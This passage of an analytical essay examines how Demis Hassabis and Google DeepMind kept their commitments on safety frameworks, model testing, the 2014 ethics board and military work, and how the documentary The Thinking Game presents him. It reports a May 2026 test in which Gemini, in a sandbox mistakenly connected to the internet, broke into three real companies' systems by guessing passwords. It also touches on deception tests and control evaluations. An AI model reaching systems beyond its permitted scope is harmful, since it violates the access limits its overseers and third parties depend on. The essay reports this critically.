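Hassabis's timetable for air gaps runs from early 2027 to early 2029, so he has not yet missed it. DeepMind's written policy has been moving in that direction. Since version 2.0 it has used a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect against more capable attackers. It recommended level 2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it.

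Version 3.1 raised the standard for weapons and cyberattacks to "2+", which adds protection against dishonest employees and well-funded criminal groups. Possible measures include background checks and a 24-hour response team. The framework doesn't mention air gaps by name, though level 4 may include measures to "isolate model weights". DeepMind calls these levels the minimum the whole field should adopt and says its own security may often be higher.

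The timetable looks tighter than it did in 2024. By October 2026, Hassabis had reportedly shortened his AGI forecast to two or three years, so AGI could arrive before the air gaps are in place.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments

Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* places the summit in the week after DeepMind's announcement, though several press reports date it to February. The companies promised to test models before deploying them, with independent evaluators where appropriate. They also promised to be open with the public about this testing and to disclose what part governments and other outsiders played in it.

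On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests. Within days it had made the model available to hundreds of millions of free users. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google hadn't answered when asked whether the British or American AI safety institute had tested the model, although it had sent earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

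TIME reported that Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document detailing specific tests. In it, Google described the model's progress in areas including hacking as "significant" but not yet dangerous. Google also said that outside testers had taken part but didn't name them. Nolan (2025) added in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that a longer report seemed to have come out in late June.

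Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said in early April that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests. She said it would publish a model card once it had collected users' feedback and prepared the final version. This approach is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's earlier statement to Patel that developers shouldn't be "live A/B testing out in the world" with such consequential systems.

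On 29 August about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. They reminded Hassabis that he had said AGI might arrive within five years. They asked Google to treat any publicly available model as deployed, set a timetable for safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it.

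A Google spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute. But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. It named three other testers, including Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

The parliamentarians were somewhat unfair about the documents. They complained of a "minimal" model card without mentioning the longer version of 28 April, and the passages they quoted from the Seoul commitments set no deadline for a report. Their case on outside testing was much stronger. Google had promised to disclose the part that governments played, but did so only after five months and repeated questions from journalists. Its reply was accurate but left out the most important fact, that the British institute had no chance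 to find a problem before the public had the model. Hassabis had told Patel that detecting dangerous abilities "ahead of time" came first, and had named government institutes among the testers who might do it.

Google was not unusually careless. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and by late August Elon Musk's xAI had published none for its Grok 4 model. The campaigners said they had picked Google because DeepMind is based in London. The comparison with other companies is still awkward for Hassabis, because he argues against one company pausing on its own on the assumption that a more careful company would lose its lead to less careful ones.

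### Gemini's entry into real companies' systems

In May 2026 the testing company Irregular asked Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company as a hacking exercise. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Gemini entered the systems of three real companies with basic methods such as guessing passwords. It stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributed the incidents to human error and reported that Gemini took no information.

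Irregular accepted that the security problems were on its side and said it had since fixed them. But a source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI laboratories hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so Google may be partly to blame. Hassabis had told Patel that developers needed hardened sandboxes that would keep the AI in and hackers out, but this sandbox didn't keep the AI in.

Irregular told the laboratories about the problem in late July. Google contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing, but it confirmed the incidents publicly only on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents during the summer. Google hadn't thought public disclosure was necessary, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Hassabis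 stopped running DeepMind on 5 August, before most of the delay.

Gemini's break-ins resemble an ability that DeepMind once treated as critical. One of the seven levels in version 1.0 of its framework was for a model that could fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on organisations with weak security. DeepMind kept a similar level in version 2.0 but dropped it in version 3.0, leaving only a level for models that give substantial help with high-impact attacks. Three break-ins during a faulty test don't prove that Gemini would have reached the old level, and DeepMind may reasonably have decided to concentrate on worse attacks. But under version 3.0, a model can break into poorly protected companies by itself without reaching any of the framework's cyber thresholds.

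The public depends on Google to learn which thresholds a model has reached. Google DeepMind publishes its test results in model cards and in longer safety reports, such as the one for Gemini 3 Pro. But Google doesn't promise in the framework to announce publicly that a model has reached a critical level. It says only that it aims to inform the authorities if a model poses a material risk to public safety that Google hasn't dealt with. The GovAI reviewer suggested that Google publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, as Anthropic has committed to do.

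### Which undertakings DeepMind kept

| February 2024 | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish rules within months | Framework in May 2024; safeguards matched to thresholds in February 2025 | Kept, but an important part came late |
| Develop better tests for deception | Control evaluations proposed in 2025; the 2026 rules don't specify tests | Partly kept |
| Tighten security within three to five years | Higher recommended standard in 2026 | Not yet due |
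| Fix dangerous abilities before general release | Google says it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro first; the British institute got it afterwards | Untested, with a late outside check |
| Ideally pause if a model disobeys and lies | Explicit halt removed from the framework in 2025 | Untested, and less binding than in 2024 |

The May 2026 incidents didn't meet Hassabis's condition for a pause. Gemini did something nobody wanted, but it stopped by itself, and none of these reports describes it lying. The condition would be hard to apply in any case, because he didn't define a lie. Chatbots often misreport their own actions by mistake, and DeepMind could hardly stop training each time. DeepMind would need to say how often a model must deliberately conceal its actions in tests before work on it stops. Version 3.1 lets staff consider a model's "propensities" when judging risk, but it sets no such limit.

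## The ethics board, independence and the exclusion of military work

Under DeepMind's current safety rules, a body inside Google decides whether the company may release a dangerous model. Hassabis had wanted more independent oversight when he sold DeepMind in 2014. At the British Museum in November 2015, an audience member complained that Hassabis had "taken the Yankee dollar". According to Bell, Hassabis replied that DeepMind had joined Google partly because senior people there liked the idea of an ethics committee. "We had already ruled out obvious things such as military or intelligence applications," he added. By the end of 2026, Google was supplying AI to the Pentagon for classified work, and Hassabis had publicly defended Google's decision to drop its ban on weapons.

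### The terms of the 2014 sale

Google and DeepMind haven't published the sale agreement, so the evidence for its terms comes mainly from journalists. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Under it, an Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind built it, and Google couldn't take over that technology unilaterally.

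Perrigo wrote in 2025 that Hassabis had also obtained a pledge from Google never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. When Perrigo asked about the pledge, describing it as part of a signed contract, Hassabis answered without disputing that the clause existed, which is good evidence that it did. But his answer doesn't show whether the clause had an end date, or whether it covered systems such as Gemini that DeepMind later built with the rest of Google.

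Less is known about the board itself. 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*, based on a magazine profile from late 2014, suggests that Hassabis was still organising it months after the sale. A source told Hodson that all three founders were members. The *Book review* of Mallaby's biography describes Suleyman as the founder keenest to press Google for a board. It also quotes Mallaby's account of a board meeting that Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

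The board therefore met at least once. Musk soon co-founded OpenAI, and Hoffman helped fund it. There seems to be no public record of a second meeting, the board's full membership or any decision. DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions, saying only that ethics oversight had been "a priority for us from the earliest days".

Even on Hodson's account, the board was better designed to protect DeepMind from Google than to protect the public, because three of its members would have been judging their own company's work. It is unclear whether the agreement still binds Google. If it does, a board whose members are not publicly known has a legal claim to control AGI, which Hassabis now expects within two or three years.

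### The review panel at DeepMind Health

Hodson gives a fuller account of another panel, which oversaw DeepMind's medical work. In February 2016 the company set up a health division under Suleyman to build Streams, a program that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Streams needed hospital records, so Suleyman appointed an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from British health care and technology.

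One of them, Mike Bracken, asked for the powers that non-executive directors have in an ordinary company. Several people told Hodson that Suleyman scoffed at the request and that Bracken left in December 2017, worried that the panel was mostly for show. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of the incident. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, argued that its members had a different kind of power because they owed the company no duty of confidentiality and could criticise it openly.

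In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later DeepMind said its health team would join it. DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that DeepMind would never connect patient data with Google's products or services. DeepMind said that no contracts had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospitals' consent. It may have kept the promise in that narrow sense, but the panel could only criticise the transfer, not stop it.

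### The attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would give them more control. In May 2021, Parmy Olson of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had rejected the request and that DeepMind had told its staff of the decision in late April. The Verge summarised her article in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

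The founders had suggested a nonprofit-style structure because, according to Olson's sources, they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. A British nonprofit company usually has members instead of shareholders, so nobody can draw its profits or sell it. Google would have kept funding research it no longer owned. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021) mentions another proposal, a partial spin-out, in which Google would presumably have kept a stake.

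Google replied that nonprofit status made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. The founders could not easily argue because DeepMind still depended on Google for its income. Olson reported that Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work. Her report didn't mention the 2014 board.

DeepMind's spokesperson said the talks had explored "different structures within the Alphabet group" and that DeepMind still had operational autonomy. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. In August 2026, Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job and nobody took over the title. One engineer told Fortune (2026) that this was a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" towards absorption.

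Hassabis didn't change his mind about independence during these years; he asked for it and Google refused. The long negotiations are good evidence that he took the question of control seriously, because they put him in conflict with his employer and brought no obvious publicity. But he stayed after Google refused, which left the military exclusion dependent on Google's willingness to keep it.

### The pledge and the principles of 2018

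In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. In June of that year Google published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. Google let the contract expire in 2019, according to Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work* (2026).

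The principles were narrower than the exclusion Hassabis had described in 2015, when he ruled out "military or intelligence applications" altogether. When Pichai announced the principles, he said Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

In July 2018 Hassabis signed the Future of Life Institute's pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding to. Legg, Suleyman and DeepMind as a company also signed. They promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. The pledge did not cover other military work, so a signatory could still sell an army translation software or software for a missile that a soldier aims and fires.

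### The 2024 letter and the change of February 2025

Google was already selling cloud computing and AI to Israel's government under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract. After the 2023 merger, DeepMind's work went into the same products. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed an internal letter asking its leaders to investigate military use of Google's cloud services, cut off military customers and set up a new body to prevent such use in future. *TIME* reported the letter that August, when some employees said they had received no meaningful reply. Google said the Israeli contract wasn't meant for sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence.

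On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of forbidden applications from its AI principles. Hassabis and James Manyika explained the new version in a post on Google's blog, writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. The revised principles still require human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

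### His explanation

Two months later Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military use for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he replied. He said the world had become much more dangerous and people could no longer assume that democratic values would win. He added that working with governments helped Google work with regulated industries such as banking and health care.

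He then argued that good AI was now a widely available commodity, since anyone could use open models such as DeepSeek and Llama for any purpose. DeepMind planned to focus its custom work on areas where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, and he thought it had a moral duty to help with these.

"Nothing's changed about our principles," Hassabis told Perrigo, because Google had always required the benefits of a project to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He was right that a test of this kind had survived from the 2018 principles, but those principles also listed things Google would not do whatever the benefits, and dropping that list was an important change. If an army wanted software to pick out people in drone footage for it to attack, Google would have had to refuse under the old list. Under the new principles it could accept, if it judged that the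 use was lawful and that more accurate strikes would spare enough civilians.

The argument about geopolitics is stronger. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and China's DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones only weeks before the policy changed. Someone who opposed military work in 2015 could reasonably reconsider after that. But Google signed the Nimbus contract in 2021, so these events can't explain how its military business began. They are a better explanation for why it later changed the rule.

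Direct income from the Pentagon is a weak explanation for the change. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google's contract was worth at most about 0.05% of its annual revenue. Good relations with the government may be worth much more, since the government can restrict a company's models, investigate its business or buy cloud services from its competitors.

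The argument about open models is less convincing. If open models could do everything an army needs, the Pentagon would have had little reason to ask for Gemini. In his 2024 interview with Patel, Hassabis also treated the spread of open models as an unsolved danger, and that danger doesn't by itself make a further sale harmless.

### The Pentagon contract of April 2026

By March 2026 the Pentagon was using Gemini on unclassified systems, according to Intelligibberish. The Pentagon also wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use on its classified networks. Anthropic refused in February, and the government responded by labelling it a supply chain risk, which led to a long legal battle. OpenAI and xAI accepted. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that senior managers at Google had repeatedly assured staff that the company would not agree.

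Around 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind and Google Cloud, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified Pentagon work. They were worried about lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). The letter became public on 27 April. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

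The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful governmental purpose". Another clause rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which summarised a BBC report. The clause's effect depends on who decides what counts as "appropriate". Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses and to know little about them.

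Alex Turner, a former DeepMind scientist, had tried to get stricter terms. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that he drafted limits, which experts in military and surveillance law praised, and sent them to Hassabis. Hassabis passed them to senior policy staff, but nothing more happened before Google signed. Turner considers the final restrictions weaker than OpenAI's.

The contract also goes beyond what Hassabis had described to Perrigo a year earlier. Gemini is not an open model that anyone can download, and "any lawful governmental purpose" covers far more than cyber defence and biosecurity. He might answer that supplying a standard model is different from building a custom weapon, which is true, but an army can use a standard model to help choose targets.

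### The answer from critics

Turner reports that Hassabis kept insisting after the deal that Google's principles "haven't changed". Turner accepts that Google can work with Western democracies, but denies that this means agreeing to every demand from one administration. Anthropic's refusal supports him because it shows that an American company could decline, although declining was expensive.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in 2023 to make electricity grids more efficient, resigned in October. In an interview for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she criticised Google's contracts with the United States and Israel and said she couldn't help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war".

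A defender of Google could reply that an elected government should decide how its armed forces use AI, because nobody voted to give a company a veto. Hassabis also thinks no single company should govern AI, but the broad international discussion he proposed to Patel is very different from a secret contract with one defence department. The word "lawful" is also a weak limit when the law hasn't caught up with the technology and the customer's own lawyers interpret it.

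Google told the BBC that it reviews all public-sector contracts in the same way, under its AI principles and acceptable use policy. In a spring memo to staff, the company said it "proudly" worked with the military, according to Fortune (2026). Current and former employees told the magazine that they had lost much of the influence that had helped end Project Maven. A Google director who resigned in June called the decision "unavoidable", Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*.

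In May, DeepMind's British staff turned to more formal pressure, voting to seek what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). After talks with the company failed, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles such disputes, on 12 November to order a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Google DeepMind said it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith.

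By 1 December organisers expected a vote soon among about 1,200 London staff. They told Steinhorn (2026), for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that they want the right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds. That right would protect an engineer who didn't want to adapt Gemini for a weapon, but it wouldn't stop Google from selling the Pentagon a model the engineer had built for other customers.

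### Who promised what

| Date | Who made the commitment | What it excluded | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Google, in its agreement with DeepMind | Military use of DeepMind's technology | Militaries buy it; wording unpublished |
| June 2018 | Google | Weapons and some surveillance | Removed in February 2025 |
| July 2018 | Hassabis and DeepMind | Support for lethal autonomous weapons | Not known to have been withdrawn |
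| April 2026 | Google and the Pentagon | Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | In force, with no apparent veto for Google |

Google made the 2014 pledge and wrote the 2018 principles, so it bears the main responsibility for abandoning them. Hassabis may have opposed some of this in private, but in 2015 he publicly cited the military exclusion to defend the sale, and in 2025 he put his name to the case for dropping Google's ban on weapons. He also told staff at a company meeting that he was "very comfortable" with the balance Google had struck on defence work.

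Hassabis may still be keeping the 2018 pledge, the one written commitment he made personally. If officers approve every strike, the Pentagon's use of Gemini might not involve autonomous weapons as the pledge defines them. Outsiders can't check because the work is classified, and Google may not be able to check either. Google supplied the model on those terms, so whether Hassabis keeps his pledge now depends on how the Pentagon uses Gemini.

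Hassabis's change of position on military work is a clearer reversal than the change in his forecasts. Revising a forecast breaks no commitment, and it is uncertain whether "many decades away" was ever his real view of AGI. His 2015 statements about military work were specific, his later position contradicts them, and Google's conduct has changed in the same direction. He gave reasons for the new policy, and in 2015 he was describing a decision already made, without promising to keep it permanently. Those points make the reversal easier to defend, but they don't support his claim that the principles stayed the same.

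He may also have had some power to resist. In 2019 Hodson reported that many DeepMind employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, and thought their loyalty gave him considerable influence over Google. Google would have found it hard to ignore a threat from him to leave in early 2025, when it badly needed Gemini to succeed. The published accounts contain no sign that he made one over military work.

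## Documentaries and other records made with DeepMind's cooperation

In *The Thinking Game* (2024), a documentary by the American director Greg Kohs, Hassabis agrees with an interviewer that when Google bought DeepMind, he got it to promise that the military wouldn't use DeepMind's technology for surveillance. He adds that he thinks autonomous weapons are "just a very bad idea". Google released the film free on YouTube in November 2025, more than nine months after removing the ban on weapons from its AI principles.

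Hassabis cooperated with the authorised documentary *The Thinking Game* and gave its filmmakers privileged access. The film is probably the most widely watched record of his career. Two remarks about AGI in it are hard to reconcile with his claim that his forecast has hardly changed.

### How Kohs came to film DeepMind

Kohs has made two films about DeepMind. The first, *AlphaGo* (2017), follows the match against Lee Sedol. Its producer, Gary Krieg, was working at Google Creative Lab when Hassabis asked whether the lab could send a camera crew to Seoul, according to Ain't It Cool News' *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday* (2025). Kohs had worked for the lab before. He and Krieg started filming in London a few weeks before the match, and by their second day in Seoul they had decided to make a feature. The film appeared on Netflix and is now free on YouTube. Krieg didn't say who paid for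 the film, but it began as a Google project.

The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026), which retells a *Wall Street Journal* article, has a grander version in which Hassabis asked Kohs how he would document a scientific turning point comparable to the Manhattan Project. Both versions could be true, and in both the idea came from Hassabis.

For *The Thinking Game*, Kohs and Krieg filmed at DeepMind from 2018 to 2024. Kohs said they had "full access to the lab" but couldn't tell one team what another was doing. According to The Express Tribune, they could enter areas closed to some staff, and Kohs often filmed Hassabis on his commute or working at home between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m.

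The newspaper also reports that Google funded the film and kept the copyright. Apple TV's copyright line for *The Thinking Game* (2024) names DeepMind Technologies Limited. Neither Kohs nor Google seems to have said publicly who had final say over the edit, but a film's owner can usually decide whether it is released. Hassabis also influenced the film. Krieg recalled him saying early on, "Focus on why we're doing it, not how we're doing it." Test audiences found the first cuts too technical, so the filmmakers removed some of the science.

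The film opened at the Tribeca festival in New York in June 2024 and went on sale online the following February. Google then put it on DeepMind's YouTube channel to mark AlphaFold's fifth anniversary. By mid-January 2026 it had nearly 300 million views, or more than 5 million a day. That figure counts plays, so it doesn't measure how many people watched all 84 minutes.

### The sale, the dangers and AlphaFold

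Kohs presents DeepMind's history as a single path toward AGI, in which the company builds AI that plays games and then uses what it has learned to predict the shapes of proteins. Near the start of the film, Hassabis says that his "whole life goal" is to solve AGI.

In their first year of filming, the filmmakers learned that solving the protein problem might win a Nobel Prize. Hoping for that ending, they pinned a card with a drawing of a medal to their planning board. They called the card "ABBA", partly to stop Hassabis guessing what it meant. The prize came about six years later.

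In the scenes about the sale to Google, Hassabis says DeepMind was short of computing power and that Google's would "accelerate our time scale to AGI massively". His investors didn't want to sell, and he says he could have got much more money by waiting. He asks how many billions you would trade for "another five years of life" to do what you set out to do. He also says DeepMind could run independently in London, do pure research and not deal with products.

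In 2018 he gave Whipple a different reason, that he hadn't wanted to run a listed company because "then your life is just earnings calls and quarterly targets". In 2015 he had told his British Museum audience that Google's support for an ethics committee was part of the attraction. He may have had all of these reasons, but the film omits the one that involved limits on Google.

His remark about computing power also seems inconsistent with his forecasts. If the sale brought AGI much closer, a 20-year estimate from 2010 should have shortened in 2014. Instead, he said in November 2015 that AGI was "many decades away". He may have realized only later how much the sale had helped.

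Kohs gives plenty of time to the dangers of AI. During a match between DeepMind's program AlphaStar and a professional player of the war game *StarCraft II*, he cuts to people worrying about military AI. One of them compares Hassabis to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Hassabis says that Oppenheimer and other leaders of that project got caught up in the excitement and didn't think carefully enough, early enough, about the morality of their work.

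Another speaker says AlphaGo was China's "*Sputnik* moment" and "launched an AI space race". Hassabis usually blames chatbots and commercial pressure for the race, but if the speaker is right, DeepMind helped start it six years before ChatGPT.

The longest discussion of AGI comes about an hour into the film, just after AlphaFold's first version proves too inaccurate for biologists to use. Protesters shout "Pause AI!" and one speaker compares AGI to an alien civilisation that has emailed to say it is coming. Hassabis then says he always wanted to create useful technologies on the way to AGI, and there is "no time to lose". He sets up a "strike team" to finish AlphaFold.

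The film shows these events out of order. The strike team was at work before Britain's first Covid lockdown in March 2020, while the protests against AI date from 2023. By putting the protests first, Kohs makes AlphaFold look like DeepMind's response to them. Each clip is good evidence of what somebody said, but the order reflects the filmmakers' own argument.

### "About a dozen" breakthroughs

In one scene Hassabis visits the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Asked how many big breakthroughs AGI still requires, he estimates "about a dozen". "I hope it's within my lifetime," he adds, and then jokes that all scientists hope that. The scene is probably from 2019, because the host who introduces his talk says that the Royal Society elected him a fellow "last year", and that election was in 2018.

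By July 2025 Hassabis was saying that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, if any. The two breakthroughs he later gave as examples came within 15 years, and at that rate a dozen would take 90 years. His 2019 estimate of a dozen may have included smaller advances, or some that researchers had already made. Or he may have decided that fewer were necessary after large models surprised him.

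Hoping for AGI "within my lifetime" would also be odd if he expected it in 2030, when he would be 53, though he was speaking lightly and may have wanted to sound modest in front of physicists and mathematicians. The remark fits well between "many decades" in 2015 and "the next decade or two" in 2022. A gradual change of mind explains that sequence better than a fixed private forecast of 2030 does.

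Other people in *The Thinking Game* openly describe changing their minds. Someone speaking for DeepMind says the technology is coming "a lot sooner" than the world realises, and sooner than "even we 18, 24 months ago thought". Another speaker describes the moment when AGI goes from something that might happen one day to something that could happen "on my watch".

Viewers could easily miss the change in Hassabis's view because Kohs shows the later remark first. Three minutes in, during news footage of the November 2023 AI safety summit, a voice that seems to be Hassabis's says AGI is "pretty close, I think". The Princeton scene comes more than 50 minutes later and carries no date.

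### What the film leaves out

In the first 72 minutes of *The Thinking Game*, nobody mentions Suleyman, the dispute over hospital data, the founders' attempt to win independence from Google, or the merger with Google Brain. These topics are also absent from Video Highlight's machine-made summary of the whole film. The last part of the film covers AlphaFold's success and its release to scientists, and ends with the future of AI.

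An 84-minute film has to leave things out, and some events happened too late to include. Google dropped its ban on weapons eight months after the premiere, although it could have added a note when it released the film on YouTube. The omission of the merger is harder to explain, because the merger happened in April 2023 and Kohs included footage from that November. By the premiere, DeepMind had been responsible for Gemini for more than a year, yet the film still includes Hassabis saying that the company didn't have to deal with products.

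The claim was not quite true even before the merger. In 2018 Whipple reported that DeepMind's software was already recommending purchases in Google's app store and saving energy in its server rooms.

Leaving out Suleyman seems to have misled at least one reviewer. Ain't It Cool News says Hassabis founded DeepMind with Legg and Peter Thiel, but the third founder was Suleyman, who left in 2019.

Reviewers disagreed about how independent the film was. Stimpson, reviewing *The Thinking Game* for Film Review Daily, called it "an honest account that never descends to being propagandist". The Reviews Hub found it engaging but described it as the scientists' own "self-propelled documentary". Common Sense, which rates films for families, called it a "corporate AI docu with big science ideas and teamwork" in its summary on Apple TV's page. The Express Tribune accepted it was "undeniably flattering"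 but thought critics who called it advertising had missed the point.

Stimpson has a good case on the science. AlphaFold's first version beat its nearest rival by almost 50% in an international competition, but Kohs still included a team member's verdict, "We knew we sucked." Hassabis also admits that he may have been wrong to attempt the problem so soon. But DeepMind later overcame these failures, so they make the ending more satisfying. Kohs left out the bid for independence, which failed.

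### Harry Stebbings's questions

Stebbings watched the film the evening before he interviewed Hassabis in April 2026 and took several questions from it. According to the transcript on Versolexis, he mentioned it when he asked for a definition of AGI and again when asking about shortages of computing power. The line about getting AI right, which he thought was Hawking's, also came from the film. He then told Hassabis he was "quoting yourself back" and read out Hassabis's remark that the world needs more coordination but is getting worse at it.

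When the interviewer repeated Hassabis's own words from a film his company owned, he replied, "Yes, for sure." He had little reason to disagree, and he only had to accept an opinion the interviewer had supplied. Someone who later finds the same opinion in the film and the interview might mistakenly count it twice as evidence that he has held it steadily.

Some of Hassabis's answers were still new. He proposed a certificate for safe models, similar to the British Kitemark for tested products. He also said developers shouldn't let AI systems write in a machine language that people can't read, because this would create "a new vulnerability".

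Stebbings asked Hassabis whether his forecast had changed over time, and Hassabis answered "Not really". Stebbings had just watched the film but didn't bring up the Princeton scene, in which Hassabis said he thought AGI needed a dozen breakthroughs and hoped to live to see it.

### The podcast, the profile and the books

DeepMind has even more control over its podcast, which it produces itself. The company's page for Hannah Fry's 2022 interview, *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis*, describes his optimism, his thoughts on consciousness and a story about meeting Stephen Hawking, but not his answer that DeepMind might need to pause near AGI. That answer is among the most useful he has given on the subject, and it is public because the company released the long conversation uncut.

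Whipple's 2018 profile for *The Times Magazine* is also on DeepMind's server, as a licensed reprint. DeepMind chose to host an admiring article, but the licence forbids changes to the text, so the reprint still includes a paragraph about patient data. Whipple mentions that in 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, censured the Royal Free Hospital in London for not telling patients enough before it gave DeepMind their records. He also mentions the calls for stronger protection of patient data when DeepMind's health team moved to Google.

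Sebastian Mallaby wrote his 2026 biography, *The Infinity Machine*, with Hassabis's cooperation. Hassabis could choose what to tell Mallaby but had less control over what Mallaby printed, and the book includes outbursts such as "This is wartime." Mallaby is still likely to have seen many events from Hassabis's side because he depended on long interviews with him.

Two earlier books are more independent. *Genius Makers* (2021), by the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz, is a history of deep learning. *Supremacy* (2024), by Parmy Olson, who broke the news of the failed independence talks, is about Hassabis and Sam Altman. Suleyman is a major figure in both. A weakness of independent books is that people who left a company unhappily are often the most willing to talk about it.

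| Source | What DeepMind or Google controlled | Unflattering material |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's podcast | The whole production | Few challenges, but a clear answer about pausing |
| *The Thinking Game* | Funding, access and copyright | AlphaFold's early failure; the comparison with Oppenheimer |
| Whipple's profile | The decision to reprint it | The censure over patient data |
| Mallaby's biography | Access to Hassabis | His anger at OpenAI |
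| Metz's and Olson's books | Only what serving staff agreed to say | The failed bid for independence, in Olson's |

### Why Hassabis gave up chess

The accounts differ even about his childhood. Hassabis was one of the world's best chess players for his age when he stopped playing seriously at about 13. He told Whipple that there were "too many fascinating things in the world to spend your whole life obsessing". Whipple wondered whether Hassabis's parents had pushed him and concluded that they "weren't really involved at all".

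In the film Hassabis says that his parents got very upset when he lost, and angry if he forgot something. Tournaments cost a lot and the family had little money, so he found chess "incredibly stressful". He describes playing a former Danish champion in Liechtenstein when he was about 12. After ten hours he resigned, too tired to notice that he could force a draw, and his opponent laughed and showed him the move. Feeling sick, he looked around the hall and wondered whether 300 such brains, connected, could cure cancer instead.

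The two versions are partly compatible. Whipple may have been thinking mainly of computers, which Hassabis's parents didn't understand, and a person can give up chess for several reasons. But in the film, the 12-year-old Hassabis already has something like DeepMind's mission, 22 years before the company existed. He described the moment decades later, when he knew how his career had turned out, and people often remember their early lives as leading up to what they became.

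Kohs also found a 1986 BBC interview with Hassabis, then aged nine. When the interviewer asks what he likes about chess, Hassabis says, "It's just a good thinking game."
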